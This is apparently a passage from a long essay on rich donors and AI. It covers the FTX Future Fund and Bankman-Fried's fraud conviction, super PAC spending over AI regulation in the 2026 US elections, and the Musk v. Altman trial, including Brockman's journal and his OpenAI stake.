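The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 under Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy for years. Bankman-Fried wanted it to be less cautious than other funders. He told 80,000 Hours that it would give $100 million to a project without "anything like certainty" that it would work, and that he hoped to be giving billions a year within a decade. The fund also let other people in the movement make grants with its money, partly to find projects its own staff would miss.

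By September 2022 the fund had committed about $160 million across several causes, including pandemic preparedness. Its AI grants included $5 million to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant with language models. It also announced prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its staff's minds about the risks from AI. Bankman-Fried wasn't sure how to spend money on AI safety. He thought the field needed thinking more than money, unless the outcome came to depend on who could buy the most computing power.

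He was more worried about which company would build powerful AI first, which helps explain his largest purchase. In April 2022 he led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic, and he and his companies supplied about $500 million of it. Tallinn has argued that other investors would have replaced his own money. That is harder to believe of Bankman-Fried, who supplied roughly 86% of the round seven months before ChatGPT appeared. Still, Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic soon afterwards, so the company might have found the money elsewhere, perhaps later and on different terms.

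Bankman-Fried's money bought him little control over Anthropic. Dario Amodei told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that he had seen enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and sell him non-voting shares. Open Philanthropy got a board seat at OpenAI for $30 million, while Bankman-Fried paid Anthropic more than 16 times as much without getting one.

### The collapse and the trial

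Alameda was FTX's largest customer and its main market maker, a firm that keeps offering to buy and sell so that others can trade. *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), the federal appeals court's opinion, describes how Alameda came to hold FTX customers' money. FTX co-founder Gary Wang testified that he and Bankman-Fried wrote special privileges for Alameda into FTX's code. These let Alameda withdraw unlimited funds and gave it a $65 billion line of credit. Some deposits that customers thought they had made to FTX went straight into Alameda's bank account.

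Falling cryptocurrency prices cut Alameda's net assets from more than $40 billion in late 2021 to around $10 billion in June 2022, and its lenders began to recall their loans. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda by then, testified that Bankman-Fried told her to repay them with FTX customers' money and to send one lender a false balance sheet. On 2 November a news site published a version of Alameda's real finances. Customers rushed to withdraw, and FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November because it couldn't pay them.

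Customers were short about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026). The total, about $11 billion, is nearly 70 times everything the Future Fund had committed. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts in November 2023. In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion.

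Bankman-Fried has argued ever since that his investments were sound and that everyone would have got their money back. His best example is the Anthropic shares. The bankruptcy estate, which sold FTX's property to repay its creditors, sold roughly two-thirds of the shares for about $884 million in March 2024 and the rest for about $452 million by June. The sales raised $1.34 billion in total, 2.7 times the purchase price. White, who writes a newsletter about the cryptocurrency industry, says the stake helped substantially to repay customers. The repayment plan gave most customers about 118% of what their accounts had been worth on the day of the bankruptcy, but bitcoin was below $17,000 that day, so customers who had owned it missed its later rise in price.

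The courts didn't accept this as a defence. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) explains that the crime was complete once he had moved the money under false pretences, however sure he was that he could return it. The appeals court upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026. Kaplan also rejected Bankman-Fried's February request for a new trial, even though Bankman-Fried had tried to withdraw it, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal rejected unanimously*.

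He has since applied to Donald Trump for a pardon, although Trump said in January that he wouldn't grant one. The application is for a pardon after completion of sentence, which would restore rights such as voting but wouldn't erase the conviction (Delouya, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Trump for a pardon*). His projected release date is 2044 (Protos, *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*).

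### What grantees lost

The Future Fund's staff resigned the day before the bankruptcy and warned that the fund would probably not honour many of its grants. Some recipients had already hired people or turned down other work. Open Philanthropy, the next largest funder after the Future Fund, invited affected groups to apply for help. But far less money was now available, so it also paused most new commitments in the same areas while it decided how much stricter to be.

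Those who had already been paid might have to return the money, because American bankruptcy law allows an estate to claw back some payments made in the years before a collapse, even from recipients who did nothing wrong. Effective Ventures, then the legal parent of both the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX-linked sources in 2022. The estate also went to court to find out what the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had done with $6.5 million from FTX. The Alignment Research Center, Paul Christiano's research group, decided to return a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors.

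Earlier that year, a listener to the 80,000 Hours podcast asked whether it was healthy for one man to hold perhaps a third of the movement's money. Bankman-Fried answered that people didn't need to fear angering him, since he couldn't "negatively fund" anyone. But a charity that had to repay a grant it had already spent was, in effect, negatively funded.

### Did wealth corrupt him?

Before he was rich, Bankman-Fried looked like a committed altruist. He gave away half his salary, became a vegan and campaigned against factory farming. When Rob Wiblin, the host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked whether luxury tempted him, he admitted only to liking nice apartments. But the appeals court lists personal real estate and a "lavish lifestyle" among his uses of customers' money.

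The trial produced better evidence that FTX changed the people around Bankman-Fried. Ellison, who like him was an effective altruist from Jane Street, testified that working under him had made her "more willing to do things like lie and steal". Nishad Singh left Facebook to join him and often wore a T-shirt that read "compassionate to the core". As FTX's head of engineering, Singh objected to the spending on celebrities and stadiums, but he also signed blank cheques that helped hide where political donations came from. Both witnesses had pleaded guilty and had reason to blame their boss, but they also admitted their own crimes, and Singh said he had known he was taking part in something "heinously criminal".

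The dates don't fit well with the idea that great wealth changed Bankman-Fried. About half of Alameda's staff left in the spring of 2018, some of them because they thought he was dishonest and careless with risk. According to trial testimony, Alameda received the first of its special privileges on FTX in 2019, the year the exchange opened. He became one of the richest people in the world only after that.

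### The double-or-nothing bet

Another reading is that Bankman-Fried never changed, and FTX failed because he acted on what he had always believed about risk. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would play, and keep playing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried wanted to be sure that the second Earth would really add value, then defended playing. When Cowen objected that he would end up with nothing, Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

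Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02, because 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02. After ten rounds, the expected value is 1.02^10, or about 1.22 times the start. But a player who loses any round has nothing left, so all of that value comes from the 0.51^10 chance, about 1 in 840, of winning every round and having 1,024 Earths.

Gamblers and investors often use a rule that John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published in 1956. For a bet that pays even money, the player stakes a share of her current money equal to the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, in this case 51% − 49%, or 2%. If she lost ten times in a row, she would still have about 82% of what she started with. But her expected gain over ten rounds is only about 0.4%, compared with 22% if she staked everything each time.

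The Kelly rule for sizing bets makes money grow as fast as possible in the long run, but it doesn't maximise the expected amount. Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter in 2020 that he would bet more than the rule recommended, because the good he could do grew almost in proportion to his money. His reasoning has some merit. The second $10 million spent on malaria may save nearly as many lives as the first, whereas a second yacht adds little to a billionaire's life. He told 80,000 Hours that the world could probably absorb at least $100 billion before good uses ran short.

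His appeal to "a thousand of you" also works for a single round. If a thousand donors each bet their own fortune once, about 510 will win and the charities will be slightly better off overall. But after ten rounds of betting everything, there is about a 30% chance that all thousand are broke (0.9988^1000 ≈ 0.30). And if Bankman-Fried really held a third of the movement's money, rather than a thousandth, his losses couldn't average out against other donors' gains.

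The taste for risk that Bankman-Fried showed in the Cowen interview fits much of what he did, and a commentator in Fortune (2022) treated the interview as an explanation of the collapse. Kaplan said at sentencing that Bankman-Fried had made "a very bad bet about the probability of getting caught". But a taste for risk doesn't explain the lying, since a risk-neutral trader can gamble his own money and tell his lenders the truth. The player in Cowen's game also stakes everyone else's lives without asking them, which may be more relevant. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried didn't think utilitarianism could justify rules against lying and stealing. Eliezer Yudkowsky intended his rule against cheating to gain power, even for a good cause, for people who reason this way.

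### Was the altruism a front?

A few days after the bankruptcy, Kelsey Piper of Vox published messages in which she asked Bankman-Fried whether his talk about ethics had been mostly a front. He said yes, then added that it wasn't all a front, "but it's a lot". He later said he hadn't expected her to publish the exchange and had mostly been referring to how companies advertise their good deeds. Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried swapped a luxury company car for a Toyota because he thought it was better for his image. From prison, he has praised the Trump administration on social media, though he was once among the largest donors to Democrats, as Delouya notes.

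Still, he gave away half his Jane Street income before he had much of an image to protect. He seems to have been sincere about giving, though also calculating about how it made him look. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he conceded that the $50 million to $100 million he had given so far could be seen as public relations and suggested checking again in a year, but FTX went bankrupt within that year.

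Selection seems to fit Bankman-Fried better than changed values, because he was willing to break rules well before he had billions. That doesn't have to mean he cared less about doing good than other altruists. Motivated reasoning may also have played a part. He testified that he thought customers were safe because Alameda's assets exceeded its debts by $10 billion, but much of Alameda's wealth was in tokens whose price depended on FTX. He also said he was surprised to learn in October 2022 that Alameda owed FTX $8 billion. But Aaronson's *The Tragedy of SBF* recounts testimony from Adam Yedidia, a friend and employee, that he had asked Bankman-Fried about the missing $8 billion during a tennis match. Yedidia dated the conversation to that summer. Kaplan found that Bankman-Fried had repeatedly lied on the witness stand, so his account of what he believed deserves little weight.

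Lenders' demands for repayment in June 2022 explain at most the timing of Bankman-Fried's theft, because he could have let Alameda fail. By then, wealth had given him far more to lose and access to billions of dollars of other people's money. Nobody can know whether he would have stolen on a smaller scale if FTX had stayed small.

### The warnings, and what changed afterwards

Some of the people who left Alameda in 2018 complained to the movement's leaders. TIME reported in March 2023 that MacAskill and Beckstead were among those who heard that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy. FTX didn't exist yet, so nobody could have warned them about its customers, and a bitter split at a young company can look like a personality clash. But Beckstead went on to run the Future Fund, MacAskill advised it, and 80,000 Hours kept presenting Bankman-Fried as a model. In *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill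 (2022) condemned any deception. One reader then wrote that it mattered more for him to explain his own part, including whether he had mentored Bankman-Fried.

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz to investigate. Mintz found no evidence that anyone at the organisation had known about the fraud, but Effective Ventures published only a summary. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened its own inquiry and concluded that the trustees had taken appropriate steps to protect the charity's money after the collapse. These findings leave open whether the leaders should have taken the 2018 complaints more seriously.

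MacAskill and Beckstead later left the boards of Effective Ventures, which decided to split its projects into separate organisations so that one legal crisis couldn't endanger all of them. A small group that included the Centre for Effective Altruism's community liaison, Julia Wise, studied reforms such as stricter conflict-of-interest rules and safer ways for staff to report misconduct, but it had no power to impose them. 80,000 Hours put a note above its interview with Bankman-Fried saying that it no longer endorsed him as a positive example.

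These changes wouldn't necessarily expose another fraud like FTX's. Sequoia had $150 million at stake and missed that one, and a charity can't normally inspect a donor's accounts. But without seeing any accounts, the movement's leaders could have asked Bankman-Fried's former colleagues why they had left, and they could have taken his money without holding him up as someone to imitate.

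## Buying political influence: election spending on AI from 2022 to 2026

Jaan Tallinn and the two former OpenAI directors all concluded that AI companies need laws to restrain them. Donors on both sides of that question now spend heavily on elections. Influence through elections is easier to check than influence through a board seat, because officials count the votes and most big spenders must report what they spend.

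Most of the money goes through super PACs, political action committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections. A 2010 Supreme Court decision made this possible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). A super PAC can pay for advertisements, letters and text messages for or against a candidate, but it can't give the candidate money or plan the campaign with them. It has to name its donors, but a donor may be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. An ordinary company PAC can give to candidates directly but has much less to give. Anthropic set one up in April 2026, and each employee can give it up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

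### Carrick Flynn in Oregon

The first expensive test was the crowded May 2022 Democratic primary for Oregon's new sixth congressional district. Carrick Flynn, a newcomer to politics with ties to effective altruism, had done research on AI policy but campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded by Sam Bankman-Fried, spent more than $10 million supporting him. Flynn came second with about 13,000 votes, or 18%, which means the super PAC spent more than $750 for each vote he got. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, won with about 37%.

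The money became an issue in the campaign. Flynn grew up in Oregon but had spent much of his career elsewhere, and his rivals asked why a cryptocurrency billionaire in the Bahamas cared so much who represented the district. House Majority PAC, which normally helps Democrats beat Republicans, then spent about $1 million supporting Flynn in the same spring that it received $6 million from Bankman-Fried. Flynn's rivals protested together, and Jeff Merkley, a Democratic senator from Oregon, said the PAC was wrong to take sides.

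The advertisements probably helped Flynn, since few voters had heard of him and he still beat several candidates with longer records in local politics. But they couldn't give him a record of his own, and his opponents could campaign against the advertisements themselves. FTX collapsed six months later, which ended Bankman-Fried's political spending.

### Two networks with opposite aims

The AI industry's main super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It supports light federal rules for AI that would replace stricter state laws. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), lists $50.3 million in receipts by the end of 2025. Half came from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, credited equally to its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and a part-owner, gave $12.5 million in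 September, and his wife Anna gave the same. By the end of March 2026, Andreessen and Horowitz had doubled their contributions to $25 million each, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which compiles FEC filings.

The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Donald Trump's super PAC, as The Nation's *Crypto, AI, and AIPAC Super PACs Are Spending in Lockstep Against Progressives* reports. Brockman gives in a "personal capacity", while OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. But after OpenAI employees protested, he backed out of a planned second $25 million donation to Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The protest seems to have constrained his giving, since nothing suggests that his aims had changed.

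Public First, a rival network that supports stricter rules, appeared a few months after Leading the Future. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI over safety and now works at Anthropic, gave $100,000 to each of two super PACs in the network.

Anthropic itself gave much more, but on the condition that the money not be used to influence elections. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm, arguing that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposing AI safeguards and that good rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. Reporters assumed the money would pay for election advertisements. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that the company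 disclosed the condition after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with a ban on political contributions by government contractors. Anthropic later gave another $20 million on the same terms.

The restricted money can still help with elections indirectly. Election work can't be the main activity of a nonprofit like Public First Action, and people usually take this to mean that it must be less than half of the nonprofit's spending. So if Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on educating the public, it could spend nearly $40 million from other donors on elections. By the end of September, it had put about $23 million into two super PACs.

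### The fight over Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose one candidate to oppose, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly. He was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, a state law that requires developers of the most powerful AI systems to be more open about safety. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for New York's twelfth district, in Manhattan, where the Democratic nominee is almost certain to win.

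The network's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company, and for the support he got from rival super PACs. He had left Palantir over its work on immigration enforcement, and a Palantir co-founder had donated to Leading the Future (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Groups that favour AI safety rules then spent more than twice as much to help him.

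| Spender | Position | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big (Leading the Future's Democratic arm) | Against Bores | $8.16 million |
| Michael Bloomberg, former mayor of New York | For Micah Lasher | At least $10 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Public First network) | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back (funded by Chris Larsen, an investor in Anthropic) | For Bores | $3.3 million |
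| DREAM NYC (AI workers and people linked to effective altruism) | For Bores | $2.5 million |

Think Big's figure comes from FEC data in Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), and the other figures come from Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. Lasher won the primary on 23 June with about 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%.

Both sides of the AI dispute can find support in this result. The safety groups outspent the industry and lost, but Lasher also had Bloomberg's money, which made outside support for the two candidates roughly equal, at about $18 million against $19 million. Lasher also had the endorsements of the governor and of the retiring congressman, his mentor. Bores's chances on Kalshi, a prediction market, rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote, so he became a stronger candidate while the industry was attacking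 him. The attacks brought him national attention and sympathetic donors, so it is hard to say whether they lost him votes overall.

Leading the Future didn't get a clear ally either. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" interested in his race that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

### Counting the winners in November

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates in 2026, and 41 of them (85%) won their elections, with two races still undecided when NDTV Profit published its count. Ten of the 17 candidates Public First backed won (59%). The industry's higher win rate is little evidence of what its money achieved, because it mostly backed people who were going to win anyway. In Louisiana and Oklahoma, for example, it spent on Senate candidates who were already frontrunners, as Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed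 AI Super PAC* noted before those primaries.

Leading the Future's 48 candidates could have won 41 races even if its spending had no effect. As a made-up example, suppose that 38 of them had a 98% chance of winning without help and the other ten had a 40% chance. About 41 would then be expected to win if the network spent nothing (38 × 0.98 + 10 × 0.40 ≈ 41.2). The close races went badly for the network. Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina and the candidate it backed with the most money in the general election, lost despite $4.8 million from two committees linked to it. Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina each lost after receiving more than $500,000 in support, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

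Some of the winners the network backed may not act as it hoped. It spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who became governor-elect of Florida and publicly supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". Public First had clearer allies in Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the broadest state AI laws and won House seats with its help. But both had supported AI rules long before Public First spent money on them.

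Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, compared with at least $54 million for Leading the Future, but the two totals may not cover the same kinds of spending. Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $18.49 million directly on elections, according to FEC data, and Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) shows another $7.88 million by the network's Republican arm, or about $26 million together. The rest of the $63 million may include public education and transfers to other committees, such as the $3 million that went to a group supporting Wiener.

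### What campaign spending achieves

Candidates with more money usually win, but donors also like to give to likely winners. To isolate the effect of spending, the economist Steven Levitt (1994) studied House races in which the same two candidates met more than once, since their appeal stayed about the same while their spending changed. He found that spending had very little effect. In *Freakonomics*, Levitt and Stephen Dubner later estimated that a losing candidate who doubles her spending gains about one percentage point of the vote.

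Field experiments suggest that campaigns persuade voters more in primaries than in general elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, 2018) combined 49 experiments in which campaigns contacted some voters and not others. Its best estimate was that contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. It did find evidence of persuasion in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't use the party label to choose.

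By that standard, Leading the Future was right to concentrate on primaries. It spent $27.38 million on them, partly because it thought money did more there to make candidates known, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The four-point gap between Lasher and Bores is small enough that advertising might plausibly change it in a primary, but both candidates had so much advertising that an extra million dollars on either side probably won few votes.

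Money may do more to get donors a hearing than to get candidates elected. In an experiment, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of them campaign donors. The group told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that these members were donors. Those offices made senior policymakers available three to four times as often as the others. A network that helped elect 41 members of Congress can expect many of them to give it a hearing, though not necessarily to vote its way.

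Voters often couldn't tell that this spending concerned AI. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's network praised McAdams for fighting "against MAGA" but praised Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, as a "MAGA warrior". A candidate who wins with such advertisements has no mandate for any AI policy, but may well feel grateful to the funders.

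### Can safety donors outspend the industry?

Donors who want AI regulation are competing with people who stand to lose a lot of money from it. If a rule would cost a company $1 billion, its owners can spend $100 million to stop the rule and still come out ahead. Safety donors get no such financial return. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz put a total of $116 million into the 2026 elections. Safety donors outspent industry donors in one New York district, but they shouldn't expect to do so everywhere if the industry responds.

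The AI industry spent less than it could have in 2026. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October and had $34 million in the bank as of its latest report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Reputation seems to have limited its spending more than money did. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and a candidate gains little from the support of an unpopular industry. Brockman's second donation fell through because of his own staff. Safety donors therefore benefited from public opinion that they had mostly not paid to shape, and they can't count on it to last.

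A more modest case for their spending is that it stops the industry from winning unopposed. Leading the Future attacked Bores mainly to warn other politicians, much as the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC had done in 2024 when it spent more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Those politicians may decide that an AI bill isn't worth the trouble, and many will stay quiet if they expect an $8 million attack and no help. They can now expect help, because Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days around the New York primary. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that its organisers credited anger at the industry's spending.

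This argument fits the evidence better than the hope of outspending the industry does, but it is hard to test because nobody can count the bills that politicians were too frightened to introduce. Voters' unease about data centres could also explain the November results. Brown won a Senate seat in 2026 by campaigning on it, and Alex Jacquez of the progressive group Groundwork Collective thinks members of Congress now fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money.

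Even if the two sides' money cancels out in elections, it may not cancel out in Congress. Most legislation needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so blocking a law is easier than passing one, which helps an industry that wants no new rules. However, Leading the Future also wants Congress to override state laws, and that takes 60 votes too. Until either side can get those votes, states such as New York and California can keep writing their own rules, which is closer to what Public First wants.

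### Private fortunes and public decisions

Some critics object to the spending regardless of which network wins. Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which works on campaign finance, described Leading the Future's donors as "a really small group of people" in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The description fits the other side nearly as well. In New York, a few AI investors and employees paid for most of the debate over AI regulation in a district where very few of them could vote. Al Olszewski, who lost a Republican primary in Montana after a super PAC spent $877,000 on his opponent, told the Los Angeles Times that a grassroots candidate couldn't compete with that kind of money. He lost by 30 points, so the ads may not have decided the race, but a candidate who believes they did has less reason to run again.

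Defenders of safety spending can answer that refusing to take part would leave the decision to an even smaller group. That is a fair defence of spending, but it doesn't justify hiding who gives or receives the money. The Campaign Legal Center has accused Leading the Future's two main arms of hiding whom they pay by sending more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware companies (Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026)). Public First gets much of its election money from a nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose the money's source. Richard Ngo warns that outsiders can't check the motives of people who gather power, and this is a bigger problem when outsiders don't know who those people are. Public First wants AI companies to be more transparent, and it could publish its own donor list without waiting for a law to require it.

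## OpenAI's founders and the fortunes they came to own

Greg Brockman, whose political donations helped launch Leading the Future, owes his fortune mainly to OpenAI, which he helped found as a charity. *Musk v. Altman*, tried in Oakland, California, from 28 April to 18 May 2026, concerned how that charity became a company worth $852 billion. Elon Musk, who started OpenAI with Brockman, Sam Altman and others in 2015, accused Brockman and Altman of abandoning its mission and enriching themselves. His lawyers obtained hundreds of pages of Brockman's private journal, including entries from 2017, when OpenAI had no shares. Few other rich people in AI have left such a candid record from before they made their fortunes. The record has gaps, however, because each side has published the passages that help its case.

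### From charity to company

OpenAI's founders wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things at least as well as people, and they didn't want Google to get there alone. In November 2015, Altman proposed a nonprofit whose board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk doubted the structure and replied that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company next to a charity. The exchange is among the emails that OpenAI (2024) published to defend itself.

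By 2017 the founders were worried about the cost of computing. Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the research, told Musk in June that a competitive laboratory now needed 10 to 100 times as much hardware as before. In July he asked for 5,000 graphics chips instead of 600, which would cost at most $18 million over the next year. He thought AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. Donors could plausibly pay for the chips, but none of the founders expected them to give billions.

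All four men discussed forming a for-profit company that summer. The talks failed in September because Musk wanted more control than the others would give him, and he left the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit's control. Its first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The board could also cancel all the equity if safety required it. Microsoft invested $13 billion on these terms between 2019 and 2023.

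After the board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023, investors told him that they never again wanted a nonprofit board to put their money at risk, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's control, then dropped that plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 the business became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no cap on returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, and Microsoft held about 27%, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*.

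### Brockman's journal

Brockman has kept a journal since 2010 because typing helps him think. In 2017 he wrote in it, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Musk's lawyers treated the line as a confession, but how bad it looks depends on when he wrote it. *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (Atkins, 2026) dates it to just days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit. The Daily Journal dates it to the period when a possible for-profit subsidiary was under discussion. If the founders were openly negotiating over shares then, many people in his position would have asked themselves the same thing.

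A letter that Sutskever sent to Musk and Altman on 20 September 2017, on behalf of himself and Brockman, is better evidence. The two men admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. They said they hadn't objected earlier to Musk's demands for control because they thought their equity was good enough. They called this attitude wrong and offered to give up the equity if working with him required it. Musk answered nine minutes later that he would no longer provide "free funding for you to create a startup".

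The most damaging journal entry is from 6 November, when Musk wanted the two of them to commit to the nonprofit. Brockman wrote that they "truly want the b-corp", a for-profit with a public mission, and that they couldn't make that commitment because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." He expected Musk to say, correctly, that they hadn't been honest with him in the end. He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit away from Musk and convert it without him.

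OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints longer extracts and argues that Brockman was explaining to himself why he shouldn't accept Musk's terms, and he never accepted them. The extracts partly support this. Brockman ranked a well-funded nonprofit second among his options, ahead of quitting. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports his testimony that the line about stealing the nonprofit concerned whether to force Musk off the board, which they didn't do.

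But Brockman gave Musk a more reassuring account. On 31 January 2018, less than three months after that entry, he emailed Musk that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit" because its duty was to humanity. This wording stops short of a promise, and *Personal diary of OpenAI's Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports that Brockman testified he never made one. Still, a reader could hardly have guessed from the email which structure he preferred.

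### What Brockman owns

Brockman told the court that his stake in OpenAI is worth almost $30 billion, about 3.5% of the company. He had invested none of his own money, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). He had planned to give $100,000 to the nonprofit but never did. He and his wife have since given $50 million to two super PACs.

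The Indian Express lists other financial interests that came out at the trial. In 2017 Altman gave Brockman a stake, then worth $10 million, in the office that manages Altman's family wealth. The head of Musk's family office warned Musk that Brockman would have "greater allegiance to Sam as a result". Brockman also owned shares in the chip company Cerebras while OpenAI was planning to buy its chips, and he had argued that OpenAI should merge with it. He said he had told colleagues about the shares but had not told Musk directly.

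When Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked about the $30 billion, Brockman answered that "compensation was certainly secondary to the mission". Daily Tribune's *Brockman reveals nearly $30-billion stake in OpenAI amid Musk lawsuit* also reports him saying that he received the equity in 2018, when nobody knew whether OpenAI would succeed, and that he didn't take part in the board's vote on it. This is a reasonable defence of the grant, since the idea that his stake would be worth $30 billion would have seemed absurd at the time.

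It is a weaker defence of Brockman keeping his entire OpenAI stake. Musk's lawyer, Molo, asked why he hadn't given most of it to the nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Donating $29 billion would still leave Brockman with the $1 billion he had wondered about in 2017. He may yet give much of the stake away, but he could transfer or pledge the shares before he is able to sell them.

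### Musk's money and his demand for control

Musk funded AI safety earlier than almost any other rich donor. In January 2015, before OpenAI existed, he gave Jaan Tallinn's Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He then gave OpenAI about $38 million, according to most reports of the trial, though Fortune (2025) reported that his lawyer put the figure at about $45 million. According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained in November 2017 that he had supplied 70% of OpenAI's cash and that other donors had barely taken part.

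For a while Musk's money bought him a great deal of influence. He co-chaired the board, and OpenAI says he had its researchers work on Tesla's self-driving software, then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy. But he had no written contract. When the judge in his lawsuit against OpenAI asked why anyone would hand over tens of millions of dollars without one, his lawyer answered that the relationship with Altman was "built on trust". At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had no charitable promise to enforce because he had attached no conditions to the money.

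In the 2017 talks, Musk wanted between 50% and 60% of the shares and the post of chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", though he expected his influence to fall to about 25% as the board grew. He registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose on 15 September. OpenAI also says he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and talked about his children controlling AGI, but it gave this account while he was suing it. In their letter, Sutskever and Brockman told him he might end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended at the time.

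Musk then proposed that Tesla absorb OpenAI, and left when the others refused. In 2019 he asked OpenAI to state publicly that he had no financial interest in its new company, and he later declined offers of equity. In 2023 he founded his own for-profit AI company, xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

A wish for control therefore explains Musk's behaviour better than a wish for profit. He even asked in his lawsuit for the damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit, although winning would also have crippled a competitor. These documents show that he wanted control while he was still funding a nonprofit meant to keep AGI out of any one person's hands. They can't show whether wealth gave him that wish or he had always had it, because he was already very rich when he co-founded OpenAI.

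### Altman without shares

Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and that it paid him only enough for his health insurance. He has since acknowledged a tiny indirect holding through an old investment fund. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring didn't give him a stake. But he has invested in companies that may do business with OpenAI, including hundreds of millions of dollars in the fusion company Helion Energy. He left its board in March 2026 because Helion and OpenAI were looking to work together.

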